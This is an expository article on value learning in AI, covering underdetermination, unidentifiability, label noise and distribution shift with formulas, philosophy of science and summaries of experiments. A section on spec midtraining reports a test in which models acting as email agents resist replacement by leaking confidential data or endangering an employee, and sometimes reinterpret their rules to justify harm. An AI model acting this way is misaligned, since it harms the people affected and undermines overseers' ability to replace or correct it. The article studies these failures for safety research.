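# Underdetermination, unidentifiability, label noise and distribution shift in value learning

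## What value learning is and the four problems it can meet

In AI research, value learning refers either to inferring people's values from data about them or to the process by which a trained system acquires values of its own. People study both because nobody knows how to write down what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* gives the usual reason for turning to data instead: even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space of possibilities.

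A hypothesis is a candidate account of the values behind the data. It specifies what should be preferred in every case, including unseen ones. A learner can settle on the wrong hypothesis for four reasons. The data so far may fit several hypotheses. The kind of data collected may be unable to separate them, however much there is. The labels may be wrong or in conflict. The system may also meet inputs unlike those in its training. A team that confuses these problems can waste money, for example by gathering ten times as many judgements of a kind that could never separate the hypotheses.

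### Two senses of the term

In the first sense, value learning produces a description of people, which can be right or wrong. The ambitious version aims for an explicit utility function, a rule that scores whole courses of events, accurate enough that a machine maximising it would serve people better than they could serve themselves. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) names inverse reinforcement learning as the primary approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step or outcome, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The paper objects that a utility function leaves out information. It can record that a woman values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first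 because of the second.

In the second sense, the product is a system with its own dispositions, and "values" needs a measurable definition. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on that topic. The researchers put 550 value-laden questions to models at intervals during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One small Llama 3 model became much more neutral on immigration after fine-tuning on real chat logs (its average probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38). The same base model moved towards support when it was fine-tuned on a synthetic set of instructions instead. This definition covers what a model expresses in answers to questions, and how far that predicts what the model would do when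 acting over many steps is an open question.

A claim about one sense needs a further argument before it applies to the other. A system may have an accurate description of what people value even though nothing in its training makes it act on that description. *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of ChatGPT, which seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication but has talked some of them out of taking it. The gap between knowing what people value and acting on it can also appear when the training signal is faultless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. In training, going to the end of the level nearly always meant getting the coin, and the agent learnt to go to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization*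 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several such examples from deep learning. It uses the term for systems that, on new inputs, competently pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

One can hold the training data fixed, infer the values behind it correctly, and still not know what values a language model trained on it will express. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups of Americans (Democrats and Republicans, for example) give different majority answers, and built eleven training sets in which one group's share ran from 0% to 100%. Anyone could infer the mixture exactly by counting the examples, but the models trained on them did not reproduce it. On reworded training questions, the models sided with the group more common in the training data more often than its share warranted.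 The pattern held when the researchers used full answer probabilities instead of top answers. The size of the effect depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the model or the groups compared.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers an argument for joining the two senses. According to the paper, a language model that learns to mimic human argument also absorbs the values implicit in it, because the mechanisms that select its next words do not separate knowledge from values. On this account, a model asked to run a paperclip factory has zero probability of proposing human flesh as raw material. This is the right kind of argument because it names a mechanism that would carry a claim from one sense to the other, but it does not support so strong a conclusion. Models plausibly pick up some values from text, and the two experiments above fit this. But the experiments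 also show that later training shifts the values a model expresses, by amounts that depend on the data and the method. Supporting a zero probability would require evidence about how models behave after such training and under pressure to reach a goal.

### From a target to use

Five stages connect what people value to a machine that acts on a learnt version of those values: a target, a process that turns the target into labels, a finite sample of those labels, a learner, and use on new inputs.

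The target is whatever the labels ought to reflect, such as one person's preferences, a group's average or a written policy. This assumes that a target exists. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter pointed out that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so even unlimited observation might not yield a single utility function.

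Labels come in several kinds. With demonstrations, people perform the task themselves, for instance by writing a good answer, and the learner imitates them. With pairwise comparisons, people choose between two answers to the same question, which is usually easier than writing a good one. Either kind of label can fail to reflect the target. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind the usual practice: each person has a preference about the answer, the task captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the truth. They doubt the first two in particular, because survey research has long found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

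The learner then fits a hypothesis to the sample. With comparisons, the usual learner is a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score and whose training makes those scores predict people's choices. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

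Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

In the last stage, developers use the reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they fine-tune a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method involves both senses of value learning, one after the other. The reward model is an inference about people, which may be accurate or inaccurate. Fine-tuning then gives the language model dispositions of its own, which may not match the reward model even where the reward model is right.

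Each of the four problems has a place in this sequence.

- **Transient underdetermination** belongs to the finite sample. More than one hypothesis fits the labels in hand, and more labels from the same source would leave only one.
- **Unidentifiability** belongs to the process that produces labels. Two different targets would yield the same labels, with the same frequencies, on every input the source can supply, so no sample of any size can tell them apart. The verdict is always relative to a source and to assumptions about how people respond to it.
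- **Label noise** arises at the same step but concerns individual labels: random error makes a label differ from the verdict that the labeller's own values would give. Conflicting labels are a separate matter, because they need no error. They go back to the target, when there are several people, criteria or instructions and these disagree.
- **Distribution shift** belongs to use, when inputs or conditions differ from those in training.

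None of the four problems is specific to the learner, but when several hypotheses fit the data equally well, the learner determines which one it selects. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it select that one.

The idealised setting of *What is ambitious value learning?* helps to separate these problems. The post assumes unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories, and watch what they do. With that much data, nobody has to act on a half-learnt utility function, and no situation is new. Any remaining doubt about what the person values then comes from unidentifiability or from a false assumption about how people's choices reflect their values.

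### An example: accurate or confident

As an example of value learning in the first sense, suppose a company shows reviewers a question and two answers, and they choose one. Hypothesis 1 is that reviewers prefer the accurate answer, and Hypothesis 2 is that they prefer the confident-sounding answer. In most pairs, the accurate answer is also the confident-sounding one.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why such pairs cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose a reward model gives an answer *a* points for being accurate and *c* points for sounding confident. If one answer is both and the other is neither, their scores differ by *a* + *c*. Hypothesis 1 (*a* = 2, *c* = 0) and hypothesis 2 (*a* = 0, *c* = 2) therefore both predict that reviewers choose the better answer 88% of the time. The predictions differ only on a discriminating case, a pair in which one answer is accurate but hedged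 and the other is wrong but confident. The score difference is then *a* − *c*, so hypothesis 1 predicts that reviewers choose the accurate answer 88% of the time, and hypothesis 2 predicts 12%.

| Problem | How it would look here | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Transient underdetermination | Reviewers have judged 200 pairs, and by chance none was a discriminating case | More pairs from the same source |
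| Unidentifiability | Reviewers cannot check facts and take a sure tone as a sign of accuracy, so those who want accuracy and those who want confidence choose alike in every pair | Another kind of evidence, such as choices made after reading a verified answer |
| Label noise | Reviewers want accuracy, but tired ones sometimes click on the wrong answer | Better labels, for instance from repeated judgements |
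| Distribution shift | The pairs came from schoolbook questions, where accurate answers sound sure; users ask about unsettled medical questions, where accurate answers hedge | Wider coverage of the questions that users will ask |

If one pair in a hundred is a discriminating case, a sample of 200 pairs contains none about 13% of the time, and a sample of 2,000 almost never does. Noise does most harm where such cases are scarce. If a sample has five of them, and reviewers who want accuracy pick the wrong answer 30% of the time, most of the five labels will favour the confident answer in about one sample out of six. Distribution shift can hurt even a reward model that has the right hypothesis. For example, a model that tracks accuracy on schoolbook questions may be unable to tell which of two medical answers is accurate.

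If some reviewers want accuracy and others want confidence, their labels will conflict even though nobody has made a mistake. Textbooks often treat this as noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, explains label noise by saying that annotators may make mistakes or disagree. However, mistakes and disagreements need different remedies. More careful labeling reduces mistakes but doesn't resolve a real disagreement, which requires someone to decide whose preference counts.

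The example is invented, but real reward models show the bias behind hypothesis 2. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge. Human raters have a related weakness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. This is a milder form of the mechanism in the table's row on unidentifiability. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but does not establish which drives the other.

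*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters were biased against hedging, but that emphatic expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the answers they rejected in the preference datasets it examined. Hypothesis 2 is therefore more realistic if "confident-sounding" means unhedged rather than emphatic. None of these results shows which of the four problems produced the bias in a given reward model. The cause could be a sample with few cases that distinguish the hypotheses, or raters who cannot check facts.

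The four problems can occur together, because each concerns a different question. Underdetermination concerns whether this sample singles out one hypothesis, unidentifiability whether any amount of such data could do so, label noise whether the labels match the labellers' own values, and distribution shift whether the inputs in use resemble those in training. One problem can also lead to another. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that irrelevant features in the data and noise in the stated preferences each made a learner more likely to learn the wrong reward. Optimising that reward then generally led the system into situations unlike those in the reward's training data, where predicted reward was high but true reward was low.

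## Values that the data so far leave open

Underdetermination is transient when the data collected so far fit several hypotheses and more data from the same source would rule out all but one. It is the easiest of the four problems to fix if someone notices it, but it can be hard to notice because a reward model that has learned the wrong hypothesis can fit its training data exactly as well as one that has learned the right one.

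### Where the term comes from

The term "transient underdetermination" comes from a 1975 paper by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar about when scientists may keep a belief that has an equally good rival. Vogel (1992) restates Sklar's distinction between transient and radical underdetermination in *Sklar on Methodological Conservatism*. Underdetermination is transient if the evidence available at a given time cannot settle which theory is right but later evidence might. It is radical if no possible evidence could settle it.

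Vogel describes a physicist who finds noise in the signal going to his measuring device. The pattern fits fluctuations in the magnetic field, and since he can think of no other explanation, he comes to believe that they are the cause. Later he realises that a vibrating component would produce the same pattern. Under Sklar's principle, he could keep his belief, since the rival explanation is no better supported. Vogel thinks the physicist should suspend judgement. That seems right, because although his evidence hasn't changed, he now knows that it never favoured the magnetic field over the vibration.

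Sklar's distinction concerns all possible evidence, but a team deciding whether to buy more labels needs to know what it can learn from one source. If reviewers cannot check facts but could be shown a verified answer before comparing responses, the underdetermination is transient by Sklar's definition, because some future evidence would remove it. The values are still unidentifiable from the comparisons the company is collecting, however many it collects.

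Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that evidence that doesn't distinguish between two theories today may do so later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives their reasons. New instruments change what scientists can observe, and theories yield predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, which also change. Two theories are therefore empirically equivalent only relative to the state of knowledge at the time. Both reasons apply to value learning, where new kinds of data correspond to new instruments and the auxiliary assumptions concern how people's choices reflect their values. A standard reply is that a theory remains underdetermined as long as it has some equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival keeps changing.

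P. K. Stanford, another philosopher, considers exact equivalents irrelevant. His *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) argues that rivals nobody has yet thought of are just as serious a problem if they fit the existing evidence equally well and if the situation recurs for each new theory. He draws on history for support. When Aristotelian mechanics was dominant, the available evidence also supported the Cartesian, Newtonian and later theories that nobody had yet conceived. He concedes that such a record is fallible evidence. In 1993, in the older debate about exact equivalents, Philip Kitcher had taken the less worried view that a rival deserves attention once someone has produced it.

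Kitcher's position is harder to defend for machine learning than for physics. Physicists cannot adopt an explanation that nobody has thought of, but a trained network can embody one, because training searches through parameter settings and is not limited to ideas its developers have had.

### How many pairs it takes

Suppose that the reviewers in the earlier company example, who choose between two answers (value learning in the first sense), never make a mistake. They always choose the accurate answer if they want accuracy (hypothesis 1) and the confident one if they want confidence (hypothesis 2). A single case where the accurate answer is not the confident one is then enough to show which they want, so the only uncertainty is whether the sample contains such a case.

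Let α be the share of discriminating cases among the pairs that the source supplies. A randomly drawn pair fails to discriminate with probability 1 − α, so *n* independent pairs contain no discriminating case with probability

(1 − α)^n

If one pair in a thousand discriminates (α = 0.001), the chance that a sample of 1,000 pairs contains no discriminating pair is about 37%, even though a sample of that size contains one on average. The chance falls to 0.7% for 5,000 pairs. For small α, the formula (1 − α)^n is close to e^(−αn), so halving the share of discriminating pairs doubles the number of pairs needed for the same assurance.

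The remaining pairs contribute nothing to this choice, however many there are. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after a choice = odds before × P(choice | hypothesis 1) / P(choice | hypothesis 2)

When the accurate answer is also the confident one, both hypotheses give the observed choice the same probability, so the fraction equals 1 and even a million such choices leave the odds unchanged. This also holds when reviewers make mistakes, as long as both hypotheses predict the same error rate. In the Bradley-Terry version, where an answer earns *a* points for accuracy and *c* points for confidence, a million such pairs would determine the sum *a* + *c* very precisely without narrowing down how it splits between *a* and *c*.

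Testing on held-out data (pairs from the same source that the developers kept out of training) is a weak safeguard. With α = 0.001, a reward model that has learnt hypothesis 2 agrees with accuracy-loving reviewers on 99.9% of held-out pairs, but it still scores the confident mistake higher whenever accuracy and confidence conflict.

A team that has thought of both hypotheses can write a few pairs on which they disagree and show them to reviewers. Random sampling has the advantage of eliminating rivals that nobody has named, which bears on Stanford's worry. If each of *k* rival hypotheses disagrees with the true one on at least a share α of the pairs, the probability that any of them survives *n* random, error-free pairs is at most *k*(1 − α)^n. With α = 0.001, this bound falls to 1% after about 4,600 pairs for a single rival. A million rivals require only about four times as many pairs, or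 18,400.

Philosophers often compare underdetermination to fitting a curve through points. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry explains, each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others. Taken literally, the analogy implies that no sample ever leaves a single hypothesis. But a large sample can eliminate every rival in a given finite list that disagrees with the truth on more than, say, one pair in a thousand. That is enough for many purposes, so the endless supply of rivals does not by itself make alignment impossible. The guarantee does not cover rivals that disagree less often than that. If a rival disagrees only on pairs that the source never supplies, its α is zero, it survives every sample with probability 1, and the problem is unidentifiability.

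### What the learner does with a tie

Training ends with one particular network even when the data do not single out a hypothesis. The learner's inductive bias makes up the difference.

Machine-learning researchers encountered this problem before they studied it in value learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They retrained the same systems with only arbitrary changes, such as a new random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). The retrained systems matched one another on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data do not test, in every application they examined, including medical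 imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the flawed predictor fits the training data best. Their example of structural failure is a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Ignoring the ink would have lowered its accuracy in training, so one would expect every seed to produce the same flaw. With underspecification, a sound predictor fits equally well, and training may or may not produce it. D'Amour and colleagues do not say whether more data would help. A larger sample will help if the combination of features that distinguishes the two predictors is merely rare, but not if the source never produces it.

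Disagreement between training runs with different random seeds is good evidence that several hypotheses fit the data equally well. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data favor only one hypothesis, because a strong inductive bias can lead every run to the same wrong one.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers neural networks, to describe how such a bias competes with data. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned one that fits the data slightly better. Let Δℓ be the extra loss per example that the simple solution incurs (loss measures how badly a solution predicts the data), and let Δλ be the extra complexity of the aligned solution. After *n* examples, leaving out smaller terms,

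log-odds in favour of the simple solution ≈ Δλ · log *n* − Δℓ · *n*

The first term grows slowly and the second grows in proportion to *n*, so the learner favours the aligned solution once it has enough data, which can be a lot. Suppose that Δλ = 10 and that Δℓ = 0.001 because the simple solution loses one unit on one example in a thousand. On this account, the learner favours the simple solution until about 117,000 examples, by which point it has seen more than a hundred discriminating cases. The noiseless calculation above, in which one such case was decisive, shows when the data settle the matter, but a real learner may need many more examples before its hypothesis follows the data.

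The problem is worse when the two solutions tie exactly. Δℓ is then zero, so only the first term remains, and the odds in favour of the simple solution keep rising as data accumulate, in proportion to *n* if Δλ = 1. A million pairs that don't distinguish the two hypotheses can therefore make a learner more confident in the simpler one, even though the reviewers have not yet judged any pair that does. The added confidence comes from how finely the network must be tuned to implement each solution.

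The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, but developers train networks by other methods, which may not find the solutions that the theory favours. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which small networks did first approach a simpler solution, which generalised, but later moved to a more complex one and ended up memorising. A bias towards simplicity helps only if the intended hypothesis is the simple one.

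### Identical training data, different values

If inductive bias determines which of the values that fit the data a model learns, developers can try to set that bias on purpose. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes this for ordinary tasks. A small training set may lack the counterexamples that separate the intended rule from plausible alternatives, so the paper's method adds a plain-language description of the task as another training signal.

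Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, did something similar for values in the second sense, those that a model itself acquires. They added a stage between pretraining on a huge body of general text and the fine-tuning that teaches the model how to behave. In this stage, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss its model spec, a document describing how it should behave and why. They did this because they suspected that demonstrations of good behaviour leave the intended principles underdetermined.

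In their clearest test, the fine-tuning data were chat transcripts that express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese better than Brie. These preferences could reflect a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data.

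The two models ended up with different values. The first preferred more affordable items in areas that its fine-tuning did not cover, such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers averaged these results over four training seeds.

The cheese data strengthened the value each model acquired, even though they could not have determined which value that would be. Li and colleagues tested models that were trained on the documents and given general instruction training but no cheese data, and these showed the intended value less strongly than the models that had both. The experiment also shows why agreement between seeds proves little. A team that had run only the affordability version, and had seen the same value emerge across its seeds, might have concluded that training on cheese preferences teaches models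 to value affordability.

More cheese preferences could resolve some of the ambiguity in the cheese data, but not all of it. A choice between an expensive American cheese and a cheap imported one would separate affordability from patriotism, and a larger dataset might well include such a choice. But no number of cheese preferences could separate a general love of affordable things from a love of affordable cheese, so those two hypotheses are unidentifiable from a source that supplies only cheese preferences.

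### Whether more examples close the gap

The cheese models are a toy demonstration, but Li and colleagues also tested the method on behaviour that matters more. In this test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only simple, single-turn conversations. A model could fit those conversations perfectly and still depart from the spec when it faced replacement.

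Spec midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. The main comparison method, based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, was fine-tuning alone on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec. It left the rates at 48% and 14%, so the advantage of the midtraining approach was large on the first model and modest on the second. These figures are also averages over four seeds.

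The content of the documents mattered too. Li and colleagues compared a spec containing five bare rules with a version that explained the values behind each rule, and with an equally long version that split the rules into many subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, including cases where a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5-32B, such reinterpretation fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Rules, like examples, can be read in more than one way, and on this measure explaining the reasons for them excluded more rival readings than adding rules did.

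A second run varied the amount of fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and held the midtraining documents fixed at 41 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This experiment bears most directly on whether the examples leave the values open only temporarily. If they do, models trained without the documents should catch up as the number of examples grows.

On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually matched the version that also had midtraining, with both close to zero harmful actions. Without written reasoning, fine-tuning progressed much more slowly, and the version with midtraining achieved comparable results with about 60 times less fine-tuning data. The sample sizes spanned a factor of 64, so fine-tuning alone needed nearly all of its 80,000 samples to match what the version with midtraining achieved with close to the fewest.

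This does not prove that the underdetermination was transient. The scaling run used a single training seed, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that behaviour away from the training data varies from seed to seed. Both versions also scored near zero on the test, so it cannot show whether they acquired the same values or only behave alike in these scenarios. Li and colleagues themselves call for harder tests. Finally, the version that caught up had learnt from written reasoning about why an action is right, which is a richer source than conversations showing only what a good model says. Its success therefore does not establish that more of those conversations would have been enough.

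There is also evidence that a bias learned from documents can fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One version was trained on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles in which AI systems choose the aligned action, a second was trained on documents in which they choose the misaligned one, and a third skipped this stage of training. All three were then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

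On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three averages did not differ significantly. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the version trained on misaligned documents did better than the version trained on aligned ones.

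This is consistent with the cheese result because the set-ups differ. Li and colleagues' documents explained the behaviour that the later fine-tuning demonstrated, so they could determine which of several readings the model adopted. OpenAI followed its documents with training that demonstrated no particular values, so there were no ambiguous demonstrations for the documents to clarify. But OpenAI used about eight times as much text and found little lasting effect, so a bias set early may not survive a long course of other training.

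### Predicting what else will change

Developers would benefit from being able to predict how a model will behave in cases its training data leave open. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is possible in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how each model's adherence to the other values changed.

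They did this with four base models and two training methods. One method used 4,000 preference pairs per value, in which one answer was clearly closer to the value than the other. The other used synthetic examples of the value in action. Public preference data covered only 49 of the values well enough, so each combination of model and method has a matrix of 49 trained values by 66 measured ones. The researchers measured the values using 11,188 scenarios in which two values lead to different actions, and had a language model score how far each response followed the measured value.

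Each entry in the matrix is the share of the available room that a change takes up. If *a* is the score for a value before training on another value and *a′* is the score afterwards, the entry is

(*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if the score rises, and (*a′* − *a*) / *a* if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5.

The researchers tried to predict the matrix from how similar the values are. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted it, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods used the model's internal activity and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of them takes the model's average activity on answers that support a value, subtracts the average on answers that oppose it, and compares the resulting directions for different values.

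The ceiling on the correlation for any measure of similarity was 0.89. It is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty might increase courtesy more than training on courtesy increases honesty. The researchers computed the ceiling by correlating each matrix with a copy in which they had evened out such differences. Squaring the correlations suggests that the best predictor accounts for roughly 20% of the variation in ranks, out of about 79% that any measure of similarity could account for.

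The wording of a value therefore only weakly predicts what else it will change. The comparison used automatic measures of text similarity, and a person who knows the models well might do better than 0.05. It is also unclear how much of the matrix reflects inductive bias, because the preference pairs came from existing datasets, where more honest answers may often be more courteous too. A change in courtesy could then come from the pairs themselves rather than from the learner's inductive bias.

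Liu and colleagues also compared the patterns of similarity between values across all eight combinations of model and training method, and found an average correlation of 0.84. If models from different developers organise values in much the same way, they may also resolve an ambiguity in the same way. In that case, if a team trained several different models on one dataset and they all acquired the same value, the team would learn more about what the models have in common than about whether the data allowed other values.

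## Values that a kind of data can never identify

When a kind of data cannot identify a person's values, as cheese preferences alone cannot identify a general love of affordable things, collecting more of it does not help. This often matters little, because many differences between hypotheses have no practical effect. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines a model of how people form preferences as identifiable if unlimited, exhaustive preferences contain enough information to infer a reward function that is behaviourally equivalent to the person's own (value learning in the first sense). Under this definition, the inferred function can still differ from the true one in ways that never affect what an agent does.

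### Sources and uses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) offers a general test for whether the ambiguity matters. It treats a data source as a function f that maps the true reward function R to the data the source would yield in unlimited quantity. For pairwise comparisons, f(R) gives the probability that a person would choose each option in each pair. If f(R1) = f(R2), no amount of data from the source can distinguish R1 from R2. The source therefore sorts all possible reward functions into groups whose members yield the same data. Unlimited data would identify the group that contains the true function, and the learner's inductive bias would determine which member of that group it learns.

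A use of the learnt reward function is a second function, g. For example, g might take a reward function and return the best way to behave in a particular warehouse. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the source if, for every pair of reward functions,

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

Bradley-Terry comparisons can't identify a constant added to every score. A company that only wants to rank answers can ignore this constant, since it doesn't change the ranking.

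Adding the same constant to the reward for every step can ruin a robot's behavior when the task ends at a goal. Suppose that a robot loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, and that a rival reward function gives it one point per step instead. If people compare two equally long clips from before the robot arrives, the rival function raises both totals by the same amount, so the two functions predict the same choices. But a robot trained on the first function goes to the goal as fast as it can, while one trained on the second never arrives, because it would stop gaining points. Knox and colleagues prove that the usual model, in which people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards, can fail to identify an adequate reward function when some routes are longer than others.

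The framework also shows that further analysis of the same data cannot distinguish between reward functions that would produce identical data, unless it adds an assumption. Combining two sources of data helps if each distinguishes between some reward functions that the other doesn't. But Skalse and colleagues caution that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

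### Arriving or getting halfway

Their most important example of ambiguity is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It starts with a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state of the environment. Shaping then changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R2 = R1 + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, which multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. The agent's reward increases by the discounted potential of the state it enters and decreases by the potential of the state it leaves.

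Suppose someone walks from a start to a halfway point and then to a goal, with γ = 0.9. The reward R1 is 0 for the first step and 10 for the second. Let Φ be 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere.

| | R1 | Change from shaping | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Halfway to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Total, with the second step discounted | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 | 9 |

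On this path, R1 pays for arriving and R2 pays for getting halfway, but both make the walk worth 9.

Shaping gives a walker with R2 no incentive to stop at the halfway point after collecting the reward of 9 there. Each step of waiting gives a reward of 9 − 10 = −1, and the discounted sum of waiting for ever is −(0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −9, which cancels the original gain. Turning back gives a reward of −10 one step after the gain, which is discounted to −9, so the total is again 0. Both plans are also worth 0 under R1.

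The same cancellation happens in any environment. The walker gains each state's potential on entering and loses it, with the matching discount, on leaving. Over a complete route, only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every route from that start. Shaping therefore never changes which route is best, as long as the discount rate stays the same. Even a lift straight from the start to the goal would give a reward of 10 under both functions.

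If a team wants a robot to walk the way the person does, it doesn't matter which function the robot learns, but it does matter to someone who reads the numbers as a description of what the walker cares about. For instance, they might want to know whether the walker enjoys reaching the halfway point or only needs to reach it, and they can't find that out by watching the walk.

### What behaviour determines

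How much behaviour reveals depends on how people turn their values into actions. If they always choose optimally, and sometimes take each of the actions that tie for best, their behaviour determines R up to what Skalse and colleagues call optimality-preserving transformations. A function R2 belongs to the same group as R1 if there is a function Ψ on states such that, for every state s and action,

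expected value of [R2 + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R1. Ψ(s) is the value of being in state s under R2, so the condition keeps the best actions best and lets the others be worse by any amount. Someone who always takes tea over coffee might prefer it by one point or by a thousand. A machine that has to decide how far to travel for tea would need to know which.

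The other standard model assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If β = 1, someone who takes tea 88% of the time must value it two points more than the alternative. Choices with errors of this kind can therefore be more informative than flawless choices. But calculating the gap in value requires knowing β. If β is 0.5, the same 88% means a gap of four points.

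Boltzmann-rational behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Suppose a lottery ends in red or blue with equal probability. A reward of 10 for red and 0 for blue gives an expected reward of 5, and so does the reverse. As long as the odds stay even, a person's decisions about whether to enter never reveal which colour they hope for. The difference can matter a great deal if a machine later faces different odds.

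In a fixed environment, most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied, including both kinds of behaviour, are enough to find the best policy (a rule for what to do in each state) despite this ambiguity. The main exception is noiseless comparisons, which reveal only how the options rank. Using the learned values beyond the observed environment requires more information.

### What more environments add

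According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity into two kinds in 2016. Representational ambiguity arises because some changes to the rewards, such as doubling them all, never affect what is optimal. Experimental ambiguity comes from watching people in too few settings. Observing optimal behaviour across a class of environments that includes every possible set of dynamics (the rules for which actions lead where) would remove experimental ambiguity. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments also reduces ambiguity for a form of noisy behaviour.

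These results are consistent with the fact that potential shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment, because Cao and colleagues considered only reward functions that depend on the current state and action, not on the state that follows. Under that restriction, R2 has to give a reward of 9 for *trying* to move from the start to the halfway point, whether or not the walker gets there.

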